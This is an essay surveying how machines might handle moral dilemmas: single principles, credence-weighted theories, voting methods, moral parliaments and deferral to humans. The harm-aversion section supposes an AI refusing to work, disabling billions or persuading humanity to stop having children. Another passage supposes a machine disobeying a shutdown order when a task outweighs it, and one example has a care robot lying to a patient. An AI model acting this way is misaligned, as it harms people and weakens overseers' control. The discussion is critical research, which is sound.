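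Even if all three premises are true, a principle that leads to terrible harm may still be correct. Thomson came to believe that the bystander in Switch must let five people die, and she knew how that would look to the five. The argument also doesn't show that a mixture of principles would do better. A system that switches between principles still has to choose one option in each case, and in a genuine dilemma it will wrong somebody whatever it does. A badly designed mixture could even lead the system to kill the one patient in Transplant but let the five die in Switch.

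### Six principles in four cases

The table gives the number of deaths under each principle and the complaint someone could make. If a principle allows several options, the system chooses the one with the fewest deaths. "Killing" means killing somebody else. The user is the bystander, the surgeon or the passenger. In the three-option case, a person decides, because a robot without interests could simply let the trolley hit it.

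| Principle | Switch | Transplant | Three-option case | One passenger, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1: the man on the side track never offered his life | 1: the young man refused and was in no danger | 1: the workman or the decider, with no reason why it should be him | 1: the passenger's own car killed him |
| Never kill | 5: turning the trolley would have saved them | 5: they needed help, but had no claim to his organs | 1: the decider had no duty to die | 1 or 5: the car kills either way, so the rule gives no answer |
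| Never kill as a means | 1: the man on the side track is just as dead | 5: as above | 1: the workman or the decider, as in the first row | 1: the passenger's own car killed him |
| Protect the user first | 1: the man on the side track never offered his life | 1: the young man refused and was in no danger | 1: the workman died so that the user need not | 5: they died to save one person who chose to drive |
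| Always sacrifice oneself | 1: as above | 1: as above | 1: the decider had no duty to die | 1: the car gave up a passenger along with itself |
| Give equal chances by lot | 3 on average: it made no difference that they were five | 3 on average: a coin decided whether to cut him up | 2.3 on average: as in Switch | 3 on average: as in Switch |

A coin toss between one death and five leads to three deaths on average. In the three-option case, a fair lottery has to give each option a one-in-three chance, so the average is (5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 2.3 deaths.

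The rules about users and self-sacrifice do not apply to Transplant, because the surgeon is safe and giving up his own organs is not an option. A surgical robot built to protect its user would therefore fall back on saving the most people, and would kill the young man. Any narrow principle needs a fallback for the cases it doesn't cover, and the fallback gives bad results in some cases too.

"Never kill as a means" does best in the table, because it lets five people die only in Transplant, where most people think that is right. It does badly in Foot's hospital gas case, where it permits making the gas because the sixth patient's death would be a side effect. "Always sacrifice oneself" fails in the robot guard case, because an attacker can defeat the guard just by demanding that it destroy itself.

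### How much of the harm the principle adds

Somebody dies in every cell of the table, so a death alone is no evidence against a principle. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2021) separate the harm that a principle adds from the harm that nobody could have prevented. They count the people an action is certain to kill and subtract the smallest number that any available action would kill. If a car's four options will kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the avoidable deaths are 0, 4, 0 and 2.

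At least one person dies in each of the four cases in the table, whatever the choice. Compared with that minimum, "never kill" adds four deaths in Switch, "protect the user first" adds four when the car spares its passenger, and a coin toss adds two on average. Minimising deaths adds none, by definition.

This is a serious problem for the second premise. If avoidable harm means extra deaths, a consequentialist can say the premise is false of his principle, at least when the machine predicts deaths correctly. The argument covers his principle only if killing the young man counts as an avoidable harm, even though five people die if he is spared. Most people would count it as one because they already think the killing is wrong. The argument therefore works against consequentialism only for people who share that judgement.

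Naumov and Yew also give each agent a limit on the cost it will accept, and show that quite different principles fit this form. A deontologist can give forbidden acts an infinite cost, and a carmaker can count only the people inside its own car. Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, suggested such a policy in 2016 when he told a magazine, "Save the one in the car." The company later retracted the suggestion and said that German law did not permit a decision for one person and against another.

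In one of their examples, four pedestrians are stranded on a highway in front of two self-driving cars that cannot stop. Each car can pull left, drive straight on or pull right into a bus. The policy forbids pulling right, because that would certainly kill the car's own passengers. If both cars are Mercedes and they plan together to avoid sacrificing any passenger in either car, every remaining plan kills the pedestrians. If the policy applies to each car separately, the cars may still choose a head-on collision, because neither car's move makes the collision certain by itself.

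That last result shows a weakness in the measure. An action that has a 99% chance of killing a passenger is not *certain* to kill anyone, so it adds nothing to the measure. The outcomes of a real car's actions are almost all uncertain, so a limit on certain deaths would rarely restrain it.

Their definition of a dilemma implies that a lottery can remove one. Suppose an agent can go left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob. She faces a dilemma because either choice settles which of them dies. If she gets a third option that kills one of the two unpredictably, she can avoid settling who dies, so her situation is no longer a dilemma under this definition. The lottery spares her a hard choice, but one of the two still dies.

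### One lie under three principles

Researchers have programmed several of these principles into a robot. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes software that takes a model of a situation and tests each possible action against a principle. The model lists the actions, what each one causes, what the agent intends and a number for how good or bad each result is.

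In one example, a care robot looks after the elderly Mr Smith, who will not exercise. The robot can falsely tell him that it will end up in the junkyard unless he starts. If it does, he will believe the lie, exercise and become healthy. The model gives his false belief a value of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5.

| Principle | Lie | Do not lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
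| Double effect | Forbidden | Does not apply |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |

The utilitarian principle compares totals, so it favours lying, which scores −1 + 5 = 4, far more than leaving Mr Smith in poor health. The doctrine of double effect forbids the lie because his false belief is the means of making him healthy. The third principle, the Pareto principle, forbids an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health but worse for the truth of his beliefs, so the principle forbids neither option.

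The same robot would therefore be required to lie, forbidden to lie or free to do either, depending on which principle its owner had selected. The verdicts also depend on the values the designers assign. If they had valued the false belief at −20, the utilitarian principle would have forbidden the lie. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that having to build these models by hand is a limitation.

How a principle defines causing a death can matter as much as a number. In another of their cases, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea. Their version of double effect permits this because the program counts an act as the cause of a death only if the person would otherwise have lived, and the heaviest person would have drowned with everyone else. By that test, Dudley and Stephens might not have caused Richard Parker's death either, if he was going to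 die anyway, but the court convicted them of murder. A finer test would count their act as the cause of his dying on that day and in that way.

In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues use the same software to sort such cases into two kinds. In Switch, acting kills someone who would otherwise live. The utilitarian principle requires action, while the Pareto principle allows either choice. In the boat, and in a hijacked plane about to crash into a populated area, the people killed by acting would die anyway, so both principles require action. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find the first kind harder, and participants' ratings supported this.

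Both programmed principles forbid leaving the plane alone, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court forbade the state to shoot it down. The principles' agreement is some evidence for their answer, but both evaluate an act by its results, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

### Whether a good rule is worth the harm

A defender of single principles can accept the argument's conclusion but deny that it matters. On this view, short-term harm is acceptable if it comes from following a rule that does more good in the long run. *Rule consequentialism* is the general theory that we should judge acts by rules, and rules by what happens when people adopt them.

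Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguished the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. A legislator chooses laws for their effects on society, while a judge asks only whether the accused broke the law. Critics of utilitarianism objected that it would sometimes recommend hanging an innocent man to deter others. Rawls replied that they should describe the institution they had in mind. He imagined "telishment", in which officials may secretly arrange the conviction of an innocent person whenever they think it best for society. A utilitarian legislator would almost certainly reject this institution, because nobody could check the officials, and people could not tell whether a convict was guilty or whether they themselves would be the next victim.

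A 2009 MIT OpenCourseWare handout asks students whether utilitarian considerations would *definitely* rule out telishment. Rawls said only that a utilitarian justification for it was "most unlikely". His argument depends on the fear and mistrust telishment would cause, so it is weaker for a practice that stays secret or people come to accept.

This division of labour suits machines well. A designer, like the legislator, can choose a rule by its overall results, and the machine can then apply it without reconsidering it. But Rawls meant this defence for rules that define a practice. A batter in baseball cannot claim a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best this time, since the rules determine what a strike is. A trolley, however, can change tracks whether or not any practice exists. A rule against turning it is closer to what Rawls called a summary of past decisions, and he accepted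 that people may set such summaries aside in extraordinary cases.

The philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. *Richard Hare*, the introduction to his work on utilitarianism.net, explains that the intuitive level supplies principles for daily life, such as not stealing. At the critical level, people work out which principles to have. A machine could follow intuitive principles while its designers did the critical thinking. But Hare says the agent must return to critical thinking when two principles conflict, as they do in the cases at issue. The machine would then need to reason about the particular case or wait for someone who can.

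Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, thought it irrational to follow a rule for its own sake. A rule that gives the best result 99% of the time is a sensible guide for someone who is in a hurry or likely to be biased, such as an unhappy husband working out whether a divorce would be best for everyone. But Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" for a person to obey the rule after calculating the consequences, if he trusts the calculation and knows that breaking the rule will prevent misery. He compared such a person to a sailor who steers by an almanac that is right 99% of the time, even after working out his true position from the stars and finding that the almanac disagrees.

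Rule consequentialists could add exceptions to their rules for cases where obeying them does harm. But Smart argued, according to Oxford University Press's *Study Questions* on his paper, that if the rules include one telling people to do whatever has the best results, rule consequentialism collapses into judging each case separately. Rule consequentialists therefore need rules that are simple enough to stay rules, and following such rules will sometimes do harm.

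Smart conceded that the sailor should trust the almanac, even knowing that it is sometimes wrong, if he is likely enough to make a mistake in his own calculation. So the dispute over a machine's rules is partly about how often the machine would be wrong without them.

### When a strict rule saves more lives

Rawls stated the comparison in words. People have reason to adopt a general rule if they are more likely to go wrong by judging for themselves than by following it. Since some mistakes are worse than others, the size of each mistake has to count as well. A strict rule does better when

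*error rate of case-by-case judgement × harm per error > share of true exceptions × cost of missing one*

Suppose a railway's software can send a trolley onto a side track, where a man is always working. Trolleys approach the junction a million times a year. In ten of these approaches, five people are on the main track and will die unless the software acts. If the software follows a strict rule never to turn the trolley onto anybody, four more people die each time than if it had turned the trolley, or 40 more a year. Without the rule, the software turns the trolley whenever it detects five people in danger. Assume that it never misses a real emergency but sometimes detects one that isn't there, and then kills the workman without saving anyone.

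| False alarms | Workmen killed by mistake each year | Extra deaths under the strict rule | Fewer deaths with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 40 | The strict rule |
| 1 in 25,000 | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 40 | Case-by-case judgement |

In the first row, the error rate times the harm is 0.0001 × 1, and the share of exceptions times their cost is 0.00001 × 4. The software correctly judges 99.99% of ordinary approaches, but the strict rule still saves 60 lives a year because real emergencies are so rare that false alarms outnumber them ten to one. Exceptions were far more common for Smart's sailor, whose almanac was right 99% of the time.

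The railway could measure the false alarms by letting the software monitor the junction for a year without controlling the switch, but would find it harder to measure how often people would try to fool the software once it had control. Someone who wanted the workman dead could put five dummies on the main track. A strict rule would give him no reason to try this, and that protection matters more when people know how the machine behaves.

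As software improves, however, this defence of strict rules gets weaker. At one false alarm in 100,000, the strict rule loses 30 lives a year, so the railway could no longer justify the rule by the number of people it saves.

A deontologist will dislike the defence even where it works, because it makes the young man's safety in Transplant depend on how often surgeons make mistakes. The calculation also requires an engineer to count moral mistakes. Everyone agrees that mistaking five dummies for five people is an error, but people who disagree about Transplant disagree about which decision is the error.

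The strict rule in the first row still causes visible harm. Each year, ten groups of five people die while working software leaves the switch alone, and their families know it. The hundred workmen who would otherwise have died by mistake don't know that the rule spared them. A company that chose this rule, even though it is the better one, would face opposition from the grieving families and have no grateful families to defend it.

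### How a harm-averse machine could be dangerous

Some designers would rather give a machine strict duties not to harm than have it do such sums. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that such a machine may still be unsafe. He calls a machine safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people, and he focuses on the worst dangers, such as human extinction.

Many deontologists accept a *harm-benefit asymmetry*, which makes the reasons against harming someone much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone to the same degree. It explains why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save another. D'Alessandro shows how it could also lead to the conclusion that nobody should have children, by adapting an argument of the philosopher David Benatar:

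1. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is harming, and causing pleasure is benefiting.
3. It is wrong to harm unless the benefits are far greater than the harms.
4. In a typical life, the benefits are not *far* greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill took a similar idea further. Ordinary acts, such as holding up traffic, change when couples conceive and so which people come to exist. Anyone who acts therefore helps cause all the harm in those people's lives, while someone who does nothing only allows harm. It seems to follow that everyone should do as little as possible. They meant this "paralysis argument" as a challenge to deontologists, not as advice.

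A machine that accepted these conclusions might refuse to work, and its owners would replace it. A deontological machine would also have a reason not to kill people to stop them from having children, because its duty would concern its own conduct rather than theirs. But D'Alessandro points out that it might expect people to use it to create enormous populations, for instance by helping them settle other galaxies. Some deontologists think a person may commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing a greater one later. By that reasoning, the machine could prefer disabling ten billion people to helping create 10²³ people. A more scrupulous machine could try to persuade humanity to stop having children, which breaks no obvious duty and might work if the machine were persuasive enough.

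Lotteries have a simpler problem, which is that they can select a far worse outcome. If a machine had to choose between human extinction and the death of half of humanity, a lottery weighted by numbers would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction. Tossing a fair coin, as Taurek proposed, would raise that chance to one in two.

The argument about children is valid, but most deontologists would reject its third or fourth step sooner than accept the fifth. D'Alessandro agrees that people treat such a conclusion as evidence against the theory, but he worries that a machine might not. That worry is reasonable for a system that reasons from fixed axioms. It is less clear that it applies to a language model, which has learned from human writing how people react to such conclusions. In an online discussion, D'Alessandro also accepted that designers can reduce many of the risks if the machine is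 weak and has only a few actions available. His argument therefore applies mainly to powerful systems with broad freedom to act, and it shows that an aversion to harm does not by itself make them safe.

### Putting the principles in order

An obvious fix is to rank the principles and put the most important safety duties first. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) makes a good case for having a machine fulfil certain duties first and pursue good results only among the options that remain. If a machine concludes that it ought to kill millions of people, its goals are far more likely to be faulty than the killing is to be right. In the terms of the railway example, true exceptions almost never occur and an error would do immense harm, so a strict ban is clearly better.

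A ranking can also keep a machine under human control. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a machine that people must be able to switch off. If obeying the order to shut down is worth 100 points, a task worth 150 gives the machine a reason to disobey. The paper proposes giving obedience *lexical priority*, which means that no number of points for the task can outweigh it. This works well because the order is usually clear. But if the machine is running a patient's ventilator, obeying at once could kill the patient.

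Duties not to harm are harder to rank first, because almost any act carries some risk of harm. D'Alessandro objects that a machine forbidden to take any risk of serious harm would be unable to act. The objection to banning only risks above some threshold, such as a 1% chance of killing, is that the machine would need a further rule for choosing between two forbidden options, such as one that might kill a thousand people and one that might kill everyone.

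Barrington's solution is to multiply the chance of each violation by its severity and round the result. Suppose each killing counts as −1 and the machine rounds to the nearest hundredth. If driving to the shops has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, it scores −0.000001, which rounds to zero, so the machine may drive. An action with the same chance of killing eight billion people scores −8,000, so the duty forbids it. The machine can also compare two forbidden options, since the worse one has the more negative score.

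Rounding is less convincing for a machine with many copies. If a fleet of cars makes 100 million trips a year, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, the risk of every trip rounds to zero, but the fleet kills about ten people a year. Barrington sees the same difficulty for a single agent who splits one killing into many small risks, and he suggests rounding less generously once an agent has taken some risks. For a fleet, that would mean adding up the risk across all the cars. The total would be −10, and the duty would forbid the whole fleet from driving, even if human drivers would kill far more people.

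Ranking duties answers part of D'Alessandro's argument, since a higher-ranked ban on exterminating people would stop a machine from doing so to fulfil its other duties. He replies that it is unclear what the machine should do when it can meet a lower duty only by doing what a higher one forbids. That objection seems weaker than the one about risk, because the purpose of a ranking is to determine which duty takes priority.

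Ranking the duties does not avoid obvious harm either. Wherever the top duty applies, the machine acts as if it had only that principle, so it causes the same harm that principle would cause alone. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a bridge to rescue a drowning person, and may have to push someone off the bridge to get there in time. If its designers rank rescue first, the robot may push that person into the water. If they rank the duty not to push people first, it waits behind the person on the bridge while the other person drowns.

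## How a system can decide without a single principle

Designers who want a system to consider several principles in the same decision, rather than follow only the top-ranked one, need a way to combine them. Much of the work on this problem concerns *moral uncertainty*, which means not knowing which moral theory is right.

### Weighing theories by credence

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that a decider should treat doubt about morality the same way as doubt about facts. The decider gives each moral theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. To evaluate an option, the decider multiplies its value on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. The total is the option's *expected choiceworthiness*, and the decider should pick the option with the highest total.

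MacAskill and his co-authors argue that it makes sense to give odds on moral claims even if moral truths are necessary truths. The thousandth digit of pi is necessary too, yet anyone who has not worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. They also describe a woman who wonders whether she may eat chicken. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally, and it would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide.

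Suppose the designers of a railway's software apply this method to Switch. They have a credence of 0.6 in a consequentialist theory on which turning the trolley is worth +4, for the four extra survivors. They have a credence of 0.4 in a deontological theory on which turning it is a wrong worth −*k*. Doing nothing scores zero on both. Turning the trolley then scores

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × *k* = 2.4 − 0.4*k*

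The score for turning the trolley is above zero only if *k* is less than 6. If *k* is 3, turning scores +1.2 and the software turns the trolley. If *k* is 10, turning scores −1.6, so the software doesn't turn it and five people die.

The method can also give the common answer about Transplant. If cutting up the young man is treated as a far more serious wrong, with a *k* of 20, operating scores −5.6. But the most obvious reason to choose 3 for one case and 20 for the other is that these numbers produce the answers most people already accept.

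The difficulty is that *k* expresses the wrongness of killing under one theory in another theory's units. MacAskill and his co-authors admit that intuition gives no answer about how a theory of rights compares with utilitarianism in a similar case. They report that Parfit called the problem fatal, but they hold that such comparisons often make sense and that a decider can put theories on a common scale even when the comparisons don't.

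Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds the exchange rates between theories arbitrary. He compares a theory that values total well-being with one that values average well-being. In a world of eight billion people, a gain of eight units for one person adds eight to the total and a billionth of a unit to the average. If one unit counts the same on both theories, the average theory has almost no influence, and any other rate seems to have no basis. There is no generally accepted way to set *k*, so the verdict in Switch depends on a number the designers have to invent.

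An absolute ban on killing creates a further problem because it makes *k* infinite. A system with a credence of one in a thousand in a theory with such a ban would have to refuse to turn the trolley, even to save a city.

Weighing can also lead to an act that is certainly wrong. In one of the book's examples, Susan has a medicine that she can give to a human or a chimpanzee, or split between them. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees matter a great deal morally or not at all. Giving all the medicine to one patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both. The authors think she should split it to avoid the risk of doing something extremely wrong.

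Weighing moral theories by credence is good advice for someone who has not found the right one, but it treats every conflict as having a right answer that is not yet known. If Sophie's dilemma is genuine, a single correct theory includes both of her conflicting requirements, so she could be certain of that theory and still not know which child to name.

### When the weights depend on the situation

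Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should change with circumstances. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade may well be wrong. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give consequentialism less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin.

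They prove that this adjustment can lead a machine to choose an option that is worse on every theory. Suppose a consequentialist theory gives the left-hand room 10 and the right-hand room 8, while a deontological theory gives the left 2 and the right 1. Both theories favour the left. With equal weights, the right-hand room scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. If the uncertain forecast cuts the weight of consequentialism to 0.1 for the left-hand room only, that room scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the robot goes right.

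Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not think the result discredits their approach. A simpler remedy may be to lower the 10 instead of the weight, because doubt about the blockade is doubt about a fact and gives no reason to believe less in consequentialism.

### Following the likeliest theory

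Designers can avoid comparing theories by having their software follow the one with the highest credence. In Switch, the software then turns the trolley however large *k* is, which seems reckless when the designers only slightly prefer that theory.

The result also depends on how the designers count theories. Suppose they realise that their consequentialism covers two slightly different versions, and they give each a credence of 0.3. The deontological theory, at 0.4, is now the most likely, so the software does not turn the trolley, even though both versions of consequentialism favour turning it. The designers could instead ask which *option* is most likely to be right. That removes the counting problem but still ignores how much is at stake.

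Gustafsson once defended following the most likely theory, but later found an objection that requires no comparison between theories. Suppose designers have equal credence in two theories and know that a forthcoming argument will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory gains, the machine will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If it follows the most likely theory, it always picks the bold option. On either theory, that policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always picking the safe option is worth 4, so the policy is worse on both theories. According to Gustafsson, the main voting methods that avoid comparisons between theories have the same problem.

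### Treating theories as voters

Voting methods give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried two of them on simulated trolleys. In one simulation, the machine can push a large man in front of the trolley, turn it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. With five people in that group, the options have these values:

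| Option | Consequentialist theory | Deontological theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Turn towards two | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Turning the trolley looks like a reasonable compromise, since it is a close second on both theories. The next table compares what different methods recommend with credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Method | Push | Turn | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
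| Weighing by credence | −2.2 | −1.6 | −3.0 | Turn |
| Likeliest theory | −1 | −2 | −5 | Push |
| Borda count | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Push |
| Variance voting | 0.04 | 0.39 | −0.43 | Turn |
| Maximin | −4 | −2 | −5 | Turn |

The Borda count uses only rankings. MacAskill explains in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* that an option's score on a theory depends on how many other options rank below it. Here the best option gets 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0, and the machine multiplies these points by the credences. The count suits theories that only rank acts, but Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that it seems to assign numerical values even under these theories. Awarding 2, 1 and 0 points also treats the gaps between options as equal. On the deontological theory above, they are unequal, since pushing the man is three points worse than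 turning the trolley, and turning it is only one point worse than doing nothing.

Variance voting rescales the theories' scores to have equal variance, then weights them by credence. Maximin picks the option whose worst score is least bad. It doesn't use credences, but it still compares scores across theories, so it also has the problem of *k*. *MET* (2026), a framework for moral reasoning in language models, includes maximin among several ways of handling moral uncertainty. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) proposes a related measure of how bad the bad cases are overall.

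Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal number of votes and scales them by credence. In a single decision, each theory does best by casting all its votes for its favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence wins, however many people are on the track. The method almost never chose the compromise in the simulation above. It became more sensitive to the stakes when the machine faced two trolleys in a row and each theory had to save some votes for the second.

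Variance voting has a stranger flaw, which is that adding an option both theories rank worst can change its decision. In ordinary Switch, turning the trolley scores −1 on both theories, while doing nothing scores −5 on the consequentialist theory and 0 on the deontological one. With credences of 0.6 in the consequentialist theory and 0.4 in the deontological one, the method turns the trolley. Suppose the machine could also press a button that would harm a huge number of people, scoring −300 and −10. This option stretches the consequentialist scale so far that the gap between one death and five almost disappears, and the machine lets the five die. Ecoffet and Lehman devised this example and saw the same reversal in many of their simulations. Anyone who could add an option to the machine's list could exploit this flaw.

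Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests that designers will not find a flawless voting method. Ecoffet and Lehman explain that a method that does not use chance must have at least one of three faults: a single voter dictates the result, an option can win even though every voter prefers another, or an irrelevant option can change the winner.

### A parliament that must agree

In a moral parliament, delegates represent different moral theories and can bargain as well as vote. For example, the consequentialist delegates might concede on Transplant in return for support on Switch.

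In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose a parliament whose members are AI systems with different training and outlooks. In their toy version, three copies of GPT-4 reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The parliament acts only when agreement is high. Dale and Saad worry that a clever argument could lead a powerful system to abandon its values, but they expect an argument that persuades one member will usually not persuade the others. Most mistakes would then be failures to act, which people can correct later.

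This is a sensible safeguard when the proposed action is drastic, but it works poorly in Switch, where the deontologist could block the turn and five people would die before anyone corrected the mistake. Copies of a single model may also share more blind spots than you would expect from their assigned roles.

### Aggregating people's judgments

Designers who do not want to choose among moral theories can let other people choose. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, designed a format for storing several theories so that a machine can apply whichever one a person or business selects. In their version of Switch, the machine acts for a transport company. Utilitarianism favours turning the trolley, and so does egoism, because five deaths would bring the company worse publicity than one. Kantian ethics and the Ten Commandments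 favour not turning it. The man on the side track would have no say in which theory the company picks.

Szabo and Modgil describe a more democratic approach that collects many people's judgments of simulated cases, infers what each person values, and combines the results into one objective for the machine. The method of combining them can affect what the machine does. For example, following a simple majority would lead a machine to push the man in Footbridge, based on the Moral Machine website's average figures.

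Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining people's judgments from combining the moral considerations in a case. To illustrate the second, they describe a system that decides whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph. Leaving the post up fails to protect a naked child but supports public access and historical memory. Removing it protects the child but suppresses history. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single consideration against an option can rule it out, neither option is permissible. Whether the system faces a dilemma may therefore depend on how its designers combine the considerations.

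Baum and Slavkovik argue that a public vote does not avoid such choices, because somebody still has to decide who may vote, how to record their views and which voting rule to use. They also think that some decisions belong to individuals. A person who objects to nudity may want a phone that blocks it, whatever most people think. The same idea counts against settling Switch by public vote, since voters cannot consent on the workman's behalf.

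### Learning which reason prevails

The delivery robot in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* can learn how to rank its duties from corrections, so it doesn't need to start with a fixed ranking. At first it may ignore a drowning person because it has no rule that people in the water should be rescued. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the rule. If the duty to rescue later conflicts with the duty not to push people off the bridge, the robot learns from the judge's feedback which should prevail.

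This approach lets people see which reason the robot acted on and dispute it, which is harder with a weighted sum. The robot can also apply what it has learned wherever the same reasons occur, but that is risky if the reasons leave out something important. A robot that has learned to put rescue first may push someone into the river for a rescue that is unlikely to succeed. The thesis discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a limitation.

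The judge is also a weak point. In the experiments, the judge was a program whose feedback followed fixed rules. Human judges disagree, and if one favours rescue and a later one favours not pushing, the robot's ranking will depend on whose feedback came last. Corrections also come after mistakes, so early training should happen in a simulator.

### Leaving some options unranked

All these methods are designed to pick a single best option. Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. His main evidence came from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy several principles at once that nearly everyone accepts. He suggested giving machines either a partial ranking,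 which leaves some pairs of options unranked, or a set of complete rankings with a probability for each.

A partial ranking fits Sartre's student well. Going to England and leaving his mother an allowance is better than going without leaving one, but neither has to be better or worse than staying with her. A machine with such a ranking can reject options that are clearly worse and report that the rest remain open.

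The machine can still go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose it plans for the student to go with the allowance, then switches to staying, which is no worse. It then switches to going *without* the allowance, which is no worse than staying. Each step was acceptable, but the mother has lost her allowance for nothing. The machine can prevent this by remembering the options it has turned down and refusing anything worse than one of them. But the ranking still gives it no reason to choose between going and staying, so if the student has to leave tonight, something else must decide.

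### Handing the decision to a human

Baum and Slavkovik list three things a machine might do when no option is permissible: choose the least objectionable one, ask a human or postpone the decision. Asking a human is attractive because it leaves a person responsible, but waiting for an answer can also cause harm, as when the firefighting robot waits so long in the corridor that both rooms burn.

Suppose the care system would misjudge 20 of every 100 doubtful silences, and a nurse on the phone would misjudge only 5. Asking the nurse would then prevent 15 mistakes. The system should ask if waiting for an answer does equally serious harm in only 2 of the 100 cases, but decide for itself if waiting does such harm in 20. Its designers also have to choose what it does while it waits for the nurse to answer.

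This calculation assumes that the nurse is more often right. In a genuine dilemma, a human has no better answer, so there must be some other reason to ask one, such as the right of the people affected to a human decision or the chance to find out what they want. The old woman could settle much of her own case by saying in advance how long the system should wait before it calls her daughter.

### Looking for a third option

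People often escape a hard choice by finding an option nobody had mentioned. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied whether language models can do the same. They assembled 307 conflicts, 156 adapted from film plots and 151 involving AI systems. They added a compromise and a "reframed" alternative to the two original options in each conflict. The reframed alternative changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in a person whom the original options ignored. Human participants gave 1,535 judgments, and 15 models chose among the same four options.

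People chose one of the new alternatives about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. The models did so 41% of the time when people had written the alternatives and 82% when GPT-5 had. The human-written and GPT-5-written alternatives belonged to different conflicts, so the conflicts may explain part of the gap, but the models may also favour the way models write. Both people and models rarely chose the alternatives in the film-based cases about safety.

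Choi and colleagues also compared alternatives written by people, mostly graduate students, with those written by three models, and measured how often each writer's alternatives won in paired comparisons.

| Writer | Compromise, overall | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
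| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models are good at writing appealing alternatives on request. GPT-5's reframed alternatives were the most popular overall but barely more feasible than people's, and nobody tried to carry any of them out. The researchers had also told the models what kinds of alternative to produce, so the study does not show that a model acting alone would look for one.

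Choi and colleagues do not claim that such alternatives solve strict dilemmas. Sophie has no third option that saves both children. A compromise can also be worse than either side's demand. If a nurse gives half the drug to David and half to the five, David dies because he needs all of it, and only two of the others survive. Searching for alternatives is still useful when a machine has time, since many conflicts that look like dilemmas are only badly described.

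### What two AI companies have chosen

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should handle moral disagreement, and neither company relies on a single theory. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions "with the interest, rigor, and humility it would bring to open empirical ones". Claude should spread its confidence across different views, which resembles weighing them by credence but without assigning numbers. On divisive political issues, it should normally give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself.

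In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to "assume an objective point of view". The models should describe the main positions on contested moral questions without taking a side, but say plainly that grave violations of human rights are wrong. OpenAI put more emphasis on whose instructions take priority, and Anthropic put more on the model's own judgment.

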